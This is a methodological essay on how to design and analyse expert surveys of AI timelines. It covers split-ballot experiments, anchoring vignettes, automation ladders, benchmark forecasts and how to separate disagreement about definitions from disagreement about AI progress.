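A small experiment could be misleading. If the sentence makes dates for tasks 1.5 times as far away but doesn't change dates for occupations, dates across everyone are on average only about 1.2 times as far away. An experiment with 254 people would usually miss this shift, and the researchers might conclude that physical work doesn't matter.

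### "Never", repeated tests and preregistration

A few answers of "never" could greatly increase the sample size calculated above. In 2023, Grace and colleagues entered each one as 100 million years, which hardly affected their published dates but would badly distort an analysis of log years. The logarithm of 100 million is 8, compared with 1.85 for a typical FAOL answer of 70 years. If 0.8% of people answer "never", roughly as happened for FAOL, the standard deviation rises from 0.5 to about 0.74, and detecting a 1.5-fold shift takes about 280 people per group instead of 127.

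The number that stands for "never" is also arbitrary. For the 2022 round, Grace and colleagues used the latest date that any other respondent had given. An analysis shouldn't depend on this choice, and comparing ranks is one way to avoid that. A rank test treats "never" as later than every date, so it gives the same result whether "never" is coded as 1,000 years or 100 million. Another way is to compare averages after removing the most extreme answers from both ends, as Grace and colleagues did when they tested for changes between 2022 and 2023.

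Dropping only the "never" answers would be a mistake. If "occupation" makes more people answer "never" than "task" does, the "occupation" group would lose more sceptics and the groups would no longer be comparable. A better approach is to offer "never" as a tick box and report how many people ticked it for each wording. A box for "already possible" would also help, because zero years has no logarithm and more people may choose that answer now than in 2023.

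The same goes for faulty answers. In 2023, Grace and colleagues excluded up to 1,356 of 17,793 answers to the timing questions, or nearly 8%, mostly because they were incomplete or gave falling probabilities. The experiment should therefore invite somewhat more people than the table shows, and report the exclusions separately for each wording.

Testing many changes creates another problem. The experiment involves at least seven comparisons: one for each of the five changes, plus the two interactions. If none of the changes had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one would look significant at the 5% level is

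1 − 0.95⁷ = 30%.

The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% threshold by seven and require a p-value below about 0.007. This raises the number of people needed to test the interactions from 1,016 to about 1,610, which would take about 10,700 invitations. AI Impacts could manage this. In 2023 it reached 18,459 working email addresses and got 2,488 answers to the HLMI and FAOL questions combined. Using 1,610 of them for the experiment would have left almost 880 people for the original questions, more than answered them in 2022.

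The correction works only if the researchers choose the comparisons before they see the data. Each respondent gives three dates, for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. Seven comparisons, three dates and, say, three ways of treating "never" give 7 × 3 × 3 = 63 possible results, and about three of them would pass the ordinary 5% test by chance alone. AI Impacts preregistered its 2023 survey, meaning that it published its plans for the survey and the analysis in advance. For this experiment, the plan should name the 50% date as the main outcome and fix the rules for "never" and for exclusions. It should also include the table of predictions, so that nobody can change an explanation's predictions to fit the results.

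### Answering again after a definition

A cheaper design compares each expert's answers to the usual HLMI question before and after they read a fuller definition. The last probe in Ben's interview worked similarly.

Survey researchers have used this method for questions about everyday life. *Different Respondents Interpret Ordinary Questions Quite Differently* (Suessbrick, Schober and Conrad, 2000) asked people whether they had smoked at least 100 cigarettes in their lives. Some people counted only cigarettes they had finished, while others counted any they had puffed on. When people answered again after reading a definition, 10% changed their answer.

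Some people would change their answers even without an explanation, so the method needs a control group. In *Clarifying Question Meaning in a Household Telephone Survey*, Conrad and Schober (2000) interviewed people twice about their housing and recent purchases. In the first interview, the interviewers left people to interpret the questions for themselves. In the second, they did the same with half the respondents, but could explain what the questions meant to the other half. Answers changed 11% of the time without explanations and 22% with them. About half of the changes after an explanation might therefore have happened without one.

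Forecasts are probably less stable than facts about someone's home, so a control group matters even more for HLMI. The control group should reread the original definition and answer again, while the other group answers again after reading something like this: "By 'every task' we mean all the work that people are paid for, physical as well as mental. Please give the date when machines could do this work, whether or not anyone uses them." The effect of the clarification is the average change in the group that read it minus the average change in the control group.

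AI Impacts would have to approve the text first, because only the people who wrote the original definition know whether they meant it to include physical work.

This design needs fewer people because it removes most of the differences between them. A sceptic who writes 200 years and then 220 contributes a small change, not a very large number. McDonald and Hanmer (2023), in *Evaluating methods for examining the relative persuasiveness of policy arguments*, note that comparing separate groups costs statistical power for this reason. If the two log answers have a correlation of 0.8, which is a guess, the standard deviation of the change is

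0.5 × √(2 × (1 − 0.8)) = 0.32.

Detecting a 1.5-fold shift then takes about 102 people, 51 in each group, compared with 254 for a simple split ballot. Recruiting those 102 people takes only 680 invitations.

The design also keeps old and new surveys comparable. Everyone answers the original question before seeing anything new, so AI Impacts could ask for the second answer in a regular ESPAI round without disturbing the series that began in 2016. Because each respondent answers twice, analysts can also see how many people changed their forecasts and by how much, while a split ballot shows only the difference between groups. Someone whose forecast doesn't change may have read the question as intended, or may have misread it in a way that didn't affect their answer.

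But answering twice makes the purpose of the experiment obvious. An expert who has just read that physical work counts can guess that the researchers expect a later date, and may give one to be helpful. Others may keep their first answer to avoid seeming careless. The control group doesn't solve this, because its members reread the same definition and so get no hint about which way to change their answers. Researchers can check for these effects by comparing the second answers with those of a separate group who see the fuller definition from the start. If people who answer twice give later dates than that group, they are probably overreacting.

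The time between the two answers may also matter. *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* describes a test in which researchers reran six published political science experiments and varied the gap between the repeated questions. AI Impacts could also vary the gap by asking half the people again immediately and the other half at the end of the survey, when they are less likely to remember their first numbers.

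The wording of the first question might also affect how much people change their answers. In the three experiments in *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion*, a total of 655 participants read arguments for and against things such as barbecuing in public places. Those whose questions used "forbid" moved further from their original view than those whose questions used "allow". The clarification could likewise affect people differently if they first answered about occupations, so a result for HLMI might not apply to FAOL.

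Asking the same people again works well for testing the explanations about physical work and feasibility, because researchers can add a sentence about either to the question. They need separate groups to test whether the questions about jobs make FAOL dates later, because anyone who answers those questions between giving a first and second date has already committed to the first.

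## Question designs that show which capability level a respondent has in mind

A split-ballot experiment measures how much a question's wording shifts a whole group's predicted dates. It can't show whether Ben had only desk work in mind, because his three numbers would look the same either way. Surveyors can find this out by adding a few questions about the machine whose arrival he is predicting. There are several ways to do this, each with different weaknesses.

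### Describing systems and asking which would count

King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, developed anchoring vignettes for a similar problem. In India, people in Kerala live longest but report the most illness, while people in Bihar live shorter lives and report some of the lowest levels of illness. The two groups evidently apply different standards when a survey asks about their health.

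The remedy is to have respondents rate a few imaginary people on the same scale they use for themselves. For a question about how much say people have in government, King and colleagues describe five people who lack clean drinking water. One of them, Imelda, is collecting signatures for a petition with her neighbours. Suppose Maria says that she and Imelda both have "little say", while Tom says that he has "some say" and Imelda has "a lot". Tom gives himself a higher rating than Maria gives herself, but he places himself below Imelda, while Maria places herself level with Imelda.

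This comparison depends on two assumptions. The first, vignette equivalence, is that everyone understands the description of Imelda in the same way, apart from random error. The second, response consistency, is that each person judges Imelda by the same standard they apply to themselves.

In a timeline survey, the vignettes would describe AI systems. The expert first estimates when human-level AI will arrive, without being given a definition, and then reads about a system that clearly qualifies: "It can do all paid work, physical and mental, better than the best people in each job. It costs less than they do and needs no help." The vignettes, shown in random order, each describe a version of this system that is weaker in one way. For each version, the expert answers "yes," "no," or "can't tell" to whether it would still count as human-level AI.

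| Change to the system | What "still counts" shows |
|---|---|
| It can't do any physical work | Physical work isn't required |
| It is only as good as a typical worker in each job | It needn't beat the best people |
| It costs ten times as much as a worker | There is no strict cost limit |
| It is a thousand separate programs, each able to do one job | One system needn't do everything |
| A person has to check its work | Some human help is allowed |

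Ben would presumably accept the system that can't do physical work, while a roboticist might not. A respondent could also accept each change separately but reject a system with all five, so a vignette that combines two or three changes is worth adding.

The same assumptions apply to experts, who have to picture the same system when they read the same description (vignette equivalence) and classify it by the standard they used when they chose a date (response consistency). Tests on health surveys suggest that differences in what people picture are the bigger problem. *Promises and Pitfalls of Anchoring Vignettes in Health Survey Research*, which used data from 52,388 people in ten countries and another 4,528 in a separate survey, found that response consistency held up fairly well, but that people from different countries and social groups understood the vignettes as describing quite different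 levels of health. *Slipping anchor?*, which used English data on mobility and cognitive functioning, rejected both assumptions for both, although a weaker test didn't reject response consistency for cognitive functioning.

AI researchers have more in common than the populations of ten countries, but LEAP's scenarios show that they can also interpret the same description differently. Bouchard read the slow scenario as AGI or nearly AGI, while some panelists thought AI had already reached that level. The scenarios run to several paragraphs and cover novels, holidays, factories and dishwashers, so readers can easily weight the parts differently. A vignette that changes only one thing makes this less likely, though experts may still disagree about what "all paid work" involves.

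Response consistency could also fail because the expert hadn't thought carefully about human-level AI when she gave a date for it. If she answered in ten seconds, she may only start to think about it when she reads a vignette about a system that can't do physical work. Her classification of that system would then be sincere, but it wouldn't reflect what she had in mind when she gave the date. Asking her to type what she meant, after she gives the date and before she sees the vignettes, would help to detect this.

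### Asking about a system that already exists

A survey can ask about a particular version of an existing model, for example, "Does GPT-6 Astra already count as human-level AI?" Everyone can look at the same model, so respondents have less to imagine. The survey then asks experts who say no, "What is the most important thing it lacks?" and "If it gained that and nothing else changed, would it count?" If the answer is still no, the survey asks what else is missing.

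The question about gaining one ability matters because a complaint about a model is not necessarily a requirement for human-level AI. In its first wave, LEAP asked panelists for the main cognitive limitations of AI systems in 2025. Murphy and colleagues sorted the answers into seven groups:

- inaccuracy, including made-up information
- shallow reasoning outside mathematics and coding
- no long-term memory
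- poor performance on unfamiliar tasks
- failure to notice their own errors or keep learning
- weak robotics
- poor cooperation with other AI systems

LEAP defined a limitation as something that holds back AI's economic value or real-world impact. A panelist who named weak robotics as a limitation may therefore have been thinking about economic value, and might still consider a system without a body human-level.

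A model's shortcomings also depend on the definition. Under the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but only 4 of 10 points for working memory and 3 of 10 for speed. That definition leaves out physical skills, so weak robotics would not count as a shortcoming.

An expert who predicts that human-level AI is 15 years away and then says that GPT-6 Astra is human-level must have used two different standards. If the expert says that Astra is not human-level, the answer is much less informative without the follow-up questions, because it shows only that their standard is above that one model's capabilities.

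The main weakness is that experts may disagree about what the model can do. Two people could both require reliable work over several days, but one might think the model already does this. Asking when they last used the model helps a little. The results also go out of date quickly, although a surveyor who repeats the question with each new model would learn when each expert starts saying yes.

### A ladder of thresholds

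In a ladder design, experts give several dates, each for a more demanding level of automation, and researchers then look for the level that matches each expert's date for human-level AI. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked for such a series of dates in a survey at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018, which got 164 complete responses. They avoided "AGI" and similar terms, and asked when AI could do 50%, 90% and 99% of the tasks that people do for pay, at least as well as a typical human. For the 90% and 99% levels, they asked about both a single broad system and many systems combined. The table gives the median number of years until a 50% chance of reaching each level.

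| Share of paid tasks | Many systems between them | One broad system |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | Not asked |
| 90% | 25 | 32.5 |
| 99% | 50 | 50 |

For many systems, the predicted wait doubled when the threshold rose from 90% to 99% of tasks, so a respondent who takes "human-level" to mean "nearly everything" may give a date decades later than one who takes it to mean "most things". Respondents were also more likely to doubt that AI would ever reach the higher thresholds. Fifteen gave at least one answer of more than 5,000 years, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues counted as "never". All 15 did so for 99% of tasks, but only 5 did for 50%.

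Their survey can't show what anyone meant by human-level AI, because it never asked when human-level AI would arrive. That question is simple to add, and the expert should answer it before seeing any rungs of the ladder. The rungs should then vary only the share of work and whether physical work is included. A sample item would be: "In how many years will there be a 50% chance that machines could do 90% of the non-physical work that people now do for pay? Count work by the hours people spend on it. The machines must do it as well as a typical worker in that job, at no greater cost."

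Suppose Ben puts an even chance of human-level AI 30 years away, and then fills in the ladder like this.

| Share of work | Years, non-physical work only | Years, all work |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 | 15 |
| 90% | 20 | 35 |
| 99% | 30 | 50 |
| All | 60 | 90 |

Ben's date for human-level AI matches the rung for 99% of non-physical work. This agrees with his invented interview, in which he had been thinking of software and added 20 years when the interviewer mentioned wiring a house. According to the table, he would have written 90 instead of 30 if he had understood human-level AI to mean all work, even with the same beliefs about AI.

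The match isn't certain, because 90% of all work is only five years further away, and people who answer in round numbers don't reliably distinguish between 30 and 35. The simplest solution is to show Ben the eight rungs again and ask which one, if any, is closest to what he meant. If he picks 99% of non-physical work, his answer agrees with the match based on his dates. If he picks all work, he either misdescribed what he was thinking or didn't apply that standard when he chose 30.

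Some errors are easy to catch. Dates shouldn't get earlier as the share rises within a column, and all work can't be automated before all non-physical work is. But 90% of all work could be automated before 90% of non-physical work, if the expert thinks manual jobs are easier to automate.

A ladder of capability levels is least informative for respondents who expect AI to reach those levels in quick succession. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to surpass human AI researchers in 2027 and give roughly even odds that it will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. When the levels are this close together, a date for human-level AI could match several of them. Which level the respondent means would then hardly affect the date, at least for non-physical work.

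Asking about several capability levels in sequence may also affect the answers. An expert who has written 30 for one level may fit the other dates around it. Someone who starts at 50% and moves up, as respondents did in 2018, may add a few years at each step just because the question sounds harder. Giving half the sample the levels in descending order would show how large this effect is. Phrasing also affects the answers. In the 2018 survey, the median respondent expected AI to be able to do 40% of tasks in five years and 60% in ten, which implies about seven and a half years for 50% by interpolation. When asked directly for the date of 50%, the median respondent said ten years.

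### Comparing the date with dates for concrete tasks

ESPAI's existing questions allow another check. If an expert expects HLMI before a machine can wire a house, that expert can't have counted wiring as part of "every task". The argument is especially strong for wiring because HLMI has to be cheaper than human workers, while the wiring question sets no cost limit.

The test is informative only when an expert dates wiring after HLMI. An expert who dates it before HLMI may have counted it as one of the tasks, or may have ignored it and expect it sooner for other reasons.

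ESPAI's random assignment of questions makes this check difficult. Grace and colleagues gave each respondent four of the 39 tasks, so each task got about 250 answers. About 62% of all respondents answered the HLMI question. If the two assignments were independent, only about 155 people dated both HLMI and wiring, split evenly between the two answer formats. The chance that one person saw two particular tasks, such as wiring and writing a machine-learning paper, was 0.8%, so only about 22 people in the whole survey would have seen both. We can therefore compare HLMI with one task at a time, but can't work out the range of tasks that any one respondent included in HLMI.

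The published dates don't show whether each respondent expects wiring before HLMI. Wiring comes first in the aggregate forecast, but that could happen even if a third of respondents put it after HLMI, as long as the others put it much earlier.

A new survey should give everyone the same five or six tasks, chosen because people might disagree about whether human-level AI must be able to do them. Experts could rank the tasks instead of giving dates: "Put these in the order you expect them: a robot wires a new house; AI proves theorems fit for a top journal; a robot performs routine surgery alone; AI runs a small company for a year; human-level AI." Any task an expert ranks after human-level AI isn't part of what that expert means by the term.

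Asking experts to order tasks is quicker than asking them to date each one, but the order can be hard to interpret. An expert may put human-level AI last because it sounds like the grandest item, which would make it seem to include every other task. Another may reasonably leave out a task that hardly any mathematician could do, such as solving a famous open problem.

### Measured quantities

Respondents can also be asked to state the level on an existing measure, such as METR's time horizon. The item might read: "When human-level AI first exists, how long a software task will it complete 80% of the time? Give the length in hours of work for a human expert." It should add that 8 hours is a working day and 2,000 hours is about a working year, because few people have an intuition for such numbers.

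In the eighth wave of the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP survey, the median expert expected AI to handle eight-hour tasks by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Both groups put AGI around 2050. A time horizon of one working day is therefore probably far below what most of them mean by AGI, even allowing for the time a panel would need to agree that AGI had arrived.

Describing a system in more detail can make its time horizon easier to imagine. METR (2026) ran a two-hour exercise in which three of its researchers planned their current work as if they had AIs with a time horizon of about 200 hours, or five working weeks. Few surveys can spend two hours on a question, but a sentence or two about what such a system could do in an ordinary week would serve the same purpose.

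An answer stated as a benchmark result leaves out everything the benchmark doesn't test. A 200-hour time horizon, for example, doesn't directly measure ability in plumbing, negotiation or surgery. Two experts could give the same answer but picture very different machines, because one expects software and plumbing to advance together and treats the number as a measure of general ability, while the other applies it only to the tasks tested.

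A 2025 pilot by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute shows how hard it is to prevent this. Ten superforecasters and eight people with experience of AI research or forecasting estimated the chance that AI progress would triple in speed before 2029. The organisers defined progress using effective compute, which measures how much more computing power older methods would need to match a newer model. This definition still relied on judgement, because no single benchmark can compare two models of very different ability. An imaginary panel of experts had to decide when the models' performance was equal, based on their economic value.

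Despite this work, METR still found signs in the written explanations that some participants had understood the concepts differently. The experts generally took a tripling to imply AGI, while the superforecasters were split. So only some participants treated the question about a rate of growth as a question about AGI.

The same pilot suggests that describing the work AI can do can be more informative than giving a benchmark score. The experts' median probability of a tripling was 20% without any conditions, and 20.5% when they had to suppose that AI outperformed human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose from 8% to 18% under the same condition. Supposing a better-than-human score on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, gave participants little information. Many expected AI to reach such a score by 2027 anyway, and one doubted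 that the benchmark captured novelty or open-ended planning. The pilot had 18 participants, so these figures are only suggestive.

### A milestone that AI has reached

Once AI reaches a milestone, surveyors can ask about the actual event instead of an imagined system. In 2023, ESPAI respondents predicted that AI would reach the mathematics milestone in 2050. The full question described a machine that gets a list of long-standing unsolved problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, and has to solve one "without more input from humans".

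On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an internal AI system had solved the Millennium problem on whether the equations for fluid motion can break down. Willison (2026), in a post with the same title, quotes the company's account. OpenAI heard rumours on 1 September that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, and set its agents to work on all the open ones and a few other problems. They had the proof about 88 hours later. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and verify it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026) puts the number of agents at 10,000.

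On a plain reading, this meets ESPAI's condition. People chose the problems, but the question allows for that because the machine starts with a list. ESPAI counts a task as feasible once a leading lab could manage it within a year, which moves the date slightly earlier, perhaps to late 2025, about two years after the survey.

An expert could still object that the agents had more human input than the question allows. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had spent almost a year on related problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and they had put their drafts into OpenAI's coding tool. In a statement quoted by Willison, Buckmaster says he asked whether the model had trained on those sessions and got no answer, though OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data. He also says that OpenAI sent its first prompt only after information about the pair's work had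 reached the company. An expert who suspects that the proof drew on their ideas might say that AI hasn't yet met the condition.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) credits the result to AI in its headline and to "mathematicians at OpenAI" in its summary.

Other forecasting questions about the same milestone had different conditions.

| Question | What has to happen | Does the September proof count? |
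|---|---|---|
| ESPAI | AI solves a problem from a list with no more human input | Yes, on a plain reading |
| LEAP | The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, reports a solution by AI or with substantial help from it | Only once the institute does so |
| Metaculus | AI "operating independently" solves a problem and a peer-reviewed journal publishes the proof | Only once a journal publishes it |

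Details like these can affect a forecast more than an expert's beliefs about AI do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also worked on LEAP, explains why he gave only a 2% chance of a solution by the end of 2027. Clay's rules require publication in a suitable outlet, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years. On his reading, the September proof can't count before September 2028, so even someone who had predicted the exact date of the proof would have been right to answer close to 0% for 2027.

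Murphy and colleagues mention only "credible reports" from Clay, so another panelist might have thought an informal statement was enough. For 2030, Mayland gave 40% and the median expert gave about 20%. Mayland suggests that Clay's rules may have lowered the others' forecasts, and warns that with a poorly defined question, "you might get 100 people forecasting 100 different questions". The Metaculus (2024) question requires a journal to publish the proof, and its 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035.

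Nobody seems to have asked AI researchers which of these conditions they think AI has met. AI Impacts could ask the 250 or so people who estimated in 2023 when AI would reach the milestone. The survey would briefly describe the facts, including the dispute, and then ask, "Has AI reached the milestone you dated?" Those who said no would choose what was missing from a list: independence from human ideas, publication, acceptance by mathematicians, a single system instead of thousands of agents, or something else. This is a guess, but most would probably say that AI had met ESPAI's condition.

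Hindsight could distort the answers, because someone who predicted that the milestone was 27 years away has a motive to find a condition that AI hasn't met. Asking the same question of researchers who never made a forecast for the milestone would show how large this distortion is.

The 27-year forecast was far too late, but this isn't evidence that anyone misread the question, since respondents may have understood it and underestimated AI. The order of their dates is better evidence of how they read it. Anyone who expected HLMI before the mathematics milestone now has to say either that HLMI has arrived or that they had the order wrong. Their explanation should show what they think HLMI still requires.

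### A short questionnaire

The questionnaire below combines the vignettes, the current model and the ladder. It leaves out the ordering task, which gives evidence in only one direction, and the benchmark question, which covers too little of what people might mean. The times are estimates that a surveyor should check on a few experts first.

| | Question | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "In how many years will there be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level AI?" | 1.5 |
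| 2 | "What were you assuming that this AI could do?" (typed answer) | 1 |
| 3 | "Does GPT-6 Astra already count? If not, what is the main thing it lacks, and would it count if it gained only that?" | 1 |
| 4 | "Would each of these five systems count as human-level AI?" | 2 |
| 5 | "In how many years will there be a 50% chance of each of these eight levels of automation?" | 3 |
| 6 | "Which of the eight levels, if any, is closest to what you meant in question 1?" | 0.5 |
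| | Total | 9 |

Each question should have its own screen, with no back button, so that respondents can't revise the first date to fit their later answers. To test an existing definition instead of a bare label, the surveyor can put the definition in question 1 and use its name in the others. Question 3 should always name a model that most respondents have used recently.

These questions take nine minutes, which is too long to add to ESPAI for everyone because the 2023 survey already took a median of 16. AI Impacts could give them to a random subset of respondents in place of other questions. A survey with only three minutes to spare could keep question 1, then list the eight levels without asking for dates and have respondents tick the one they meant.

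## Separating disagreement about words from disagreement about AI

If a survey records what each expert meant as well as the date they gave, researchers can divide the disagreement over dates into two parts. One part comes from experts meaning different things, and the other comes from their expecting AI to develop at different speeds.

### How much a difference in meaning can explain

The calculation uses the logarithms of the answers in years. Let wᵣ be the share of respondents with reading r, mᵣ their average log answer, sᵣ the standard deviation of their log answers, and m the average for everyone. Then

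variance of all log answers = Σ wᵣ(mᵣ − m)² + Σ wᵣsᵣ²

The first sum shows how far apart the readings are. The second shows how much people with the same reading still disagree.

Suppose half the experts take the question to mean desk work and typically answer 20 years, while the other half take it to mean all work and typically answer 80. This fourfold gap is about as wide as the one between ESPAI's questions on tasks and occupations. In base-10 logs the two answers are 0.602 apart, so each is 0.301 from their average. If the standard deviation within each reading is 0.5, the variance is 0.301² = 0.091 between readings and 0.5² = 0.25 within them. Differences in reading therefore account for 0.091 / 0.341, or about 27%, of the total variance.

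Getting everyone to adopt the same reading would therefore narrow the range of answers less than the fourfold gap suggests. When some experts think of desk work and others of all work, the middle two-thirds of answers run from about 10 years to 150, a 15-fold range. If everyone thought of desk work, they would run from about 6 years to 63, which is still a tenfold range. The difference in readings would explain half the variance only if the two readings had typical answers ten times apart. It explains less when one reading is rare. With the fourfold gap, if only 10% of experts thought of all work, the share of variance explained would fall to about 12%.

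The difference in wording explains almost exactly the same share of the variance in ESPAI's real answers as in the invented case. In the 2023 data that Adamczewski reanalysed, the middle 70% of fixed-probabilities answers for a 50% chance ran from 7 to 50 years for HLMI and from 20 to 200 for full automation of labor (FAOL). If the base-10 logs of the answers follow a bell curve, their standard deviations are about 0.41 and 0.48. When the two groups are pooled equally, the 3.5-fold gap between their medians accounts for about 27% of the variance. This is the widest known gap between wordings, but nearly three-quarters of the variance is among people who answered the same question.

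Not all of that remainder is disagreement about AI. People who saw the same question may still have read it differently, and some of the variation is noise.

Mistakes in recording what people meant also make readings look less important than they are. If the survey puts 20% of the people with each reading in the wrong group, the apparent gap between the groups shrinks to 60% of its true size, and the share of variance explained falls from 27% to about 10%. The result can also be misleading if people's readings are linked to their beliefs about AI. For example, if roboticists are more likely to count physical work and also more pessimistic about AI, the formula attributes some of their pessimism to their reading.

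The questionnaire's thresholds partly avoid both problems, because every expert dates the same levels of automation. Researchers could compare the variance of the dates for "human-level AI" with the variance for one threshold, such as automation of 90% of non-physical work. If the dates for that threshold are nearly as spread out, differences in what experts mean by "human-level AI" can't explain much of their disagreement about when it will arrive.

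### When the meaning is hardly in doubt

Another approach is to look at questions that leave little room for interpretation, such as those about METR's time horizon. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve that predicts an AI agent's chance of success. In spring 2026, LEAP's median superforecaster expected AI to handle eight-hour tasks by 2028 and the median expert by 2030, while the Forecasting Research Institute reports a median of 2037 for the public. These dates were roughly 2, 4 and 11 years away. The gap between superforecasters and the public is more than fivefold, wider than the gap between tasks and occupations. Some members of the public may not have understood the benchmark, but this is less likely to explain the twofold gap between superforecasters and experts.

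Forecasts for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with checkable answers, also differed widely. The AI Digest ran a survey for 2025 with 421 forecasters, mostly from its newsletter and social media, and the research group Epoch AI scored it. The median forecast for the best score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, describes joining LEAP in August 2025 and forecasting 32% for the end of 2026. Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel, yet expected less progress by the end of 2026 than the AI Digest's median forecaster expected by the end of 2025. By September 2026 the best score was 94%.

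LEAP's experts were also too cautious about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the median expert in late 2025 predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The forecasters also disagreed a lot, and a quarter of superforecasters predicted at least 60% by 2030.

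Even this benchmark leaves some ambiguity. Its problems change over time, and a commenter on the institute's post noted that GPT-5.2's 33% was 5 problems out of 15, so each problem is worth almost 7 percentage points. Todd gives the best score at the end of 2025 as 53%, which would be 8 out of 15. But a forecast of 14% is too low by either figure.

Similarly, before LEAP's spring survey closed, a model had already passed the public's median forecast for the end of 2026 on METR's benchmark and nearly reached the experts' median.

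A mistake that nearly all experts make isn't a disagreement among them, but it does show that experts can understand a question and still expect AI to progress much too slowly. So a late date for HLMI doesn't prove that an expert had a very demanding definition in mind.

Todd's explanations for the errors are also about AI, not wording. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, and Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the faster and slower trends. Todd also hadn't appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

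Epoch AI checked whether forecasters had misread one question. The AI Digest had asked for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025, meaning the rate of revenue at that point scaled up to a year. The median forecast was $16 billion and the outcome was $30.4 billion. Of 33 written explanations, nine clearly referred to annualised revenue, two clearly referred to revenue over the whole year, and 22 were too vague to classify. Misreading was therefore probably not the main cause of the low forecasts.

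The question's partly outdated starting figure mattered more. It was $4.7 billion, when the true figure was about $6.4 billion. If the median forecaster had applied the same growth to the right figure, they would have forecast about $22 billion. The rest of the error came from underestimating revenue growth.

Accurate benchmark forecasts may not show who is right about HLMI. AI Digest forecasters who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. People can also agree on benchmark forecasts and still disagree about HLMI. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued for timelines of several decades. They disagree about how much benchmarks reveal about progress towards HLMI. This is a disagreement about AI, but two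 people who agreed about AI could give equally different dates if one of them required more of a system before calling it HLMI.

### Answers made up on the spot

Many experts may have no particular capability level in mind when they answer, although this section has so far assumed that they do. A researcher who has never wondered when machines will do every task is still offered $50 to fill in three boxes, and will probably write something. If an interviewer later asks what she meant, she may make up an answer on the spot.

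The political scientist Philip Converse raised this problem in the 1960s. He studied Americans who had answered the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some questions, such as whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, many people changed sides between interviews. If they had been gradually changing their minds, their answers should have differed more over four years than over two, but they did not. Converse concluded that some people had firm opinions and the rest answered more or less at random. He called these random answers "non-attitudes".

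Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that vague questions could produce the same pattern. If someone has a fixed opinion and each interview measures it with a new random error, answers four years apart will agree as well as answers two years apart. After correcting for such errors, Achen found that people's opinions were quite stable. In 1992 John Zaller and Stanley Feldman proposed that most people have several conflicting thoughts about an issue and answer from whichever ones come to mind. On this view, a person has no single opinion for a survey to measure, though their answer isn't random.

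Zaller and Feldman's account seems to fit ESPAI best. If most answers were random, respondents should give similar dates for tasks and occupations, but they put FAOL much later in all three published rounds. That gap is easier to explain if "every task" reminds people of chatbots and "all occupations" reminds them of surgeons. If so, there may be no definite answer to what an expert "really" meant by human-level AI, although a clear definition can still influence which thoughts come to mind.

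In the AI Impacts *FAQ*, Katja Grace lists inconsistent answers to differently worded questions among the survey's most serious weaknesses. She adds that the predictions vary so much that individual experts must be fairly inaccurate on average, though this doesn't show whether their combined forecast is accurate.

### Telling the cases apart

To help distinguish a considered answer from an invented one, researchers can ask the same question again, compare the answer with the expert's other answers, and see whether giving a definition changes the expert's predicted date. The table shows what to expect.

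| What lies behind the date | Asked again soon | Compared with the expert's other answers | After reading a fuller definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The intended capability level | Similar date | Consistent | Little change |
| A different capability level | Similar date | Consistent with the expert's own reading | Moves in a predictable direction |
| A number remembered from a talk or article | Similar date | Often inconsistent | Little change |
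| Nothing definite | Often a different date | Often inconsistent | May move either way |

No single check is enough, as the first and third rows show. Someone who always says "2040" may look just like someone with a clear definition until researchers compare the date with other answers.

#### Agreement between answers

In Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey, most respondents predicted when AI would reach human-level machine intelligence and when it would reach three narrower milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel. The two sets of dates had no detectable correlation (p = 0.70 and 0.79 in two versions of the analysis), although someone who expects AI to develop quickly should tend to give early dates for both.

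We would expect this if many of the dates for human-level AI were improvised. We might also see it if respondents had firm but very different definitions, or thought that milestones such as laundry and novels were poor evidence about the last few obstacles. The milestone question also adds some noise because it asked when something would be achieved "and made public", which depends on what companies choose to reveal.

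The AI Digest's forecasters were more consistent, since those with early HLMI dates also expected higher scores on FrontierMath. They had volunteered for a survey about AI forecasting, so they had probably thought more about HLMI than the typical conference author had. AI Impacts could test this explanation with its existing data by checking whether researchers who have thought more about advanced AI give more consistent dates.

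#### Asking the same people again

A repeat survey may reveal little. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 49 researchers in both 2016 and 2019, and the group's combined date for HLMI didn't change significantly overall. Answers in the fixed-years format did change significantly (p = 0.03), but answers in the fixed-probabilities format did not (p = 0.86).

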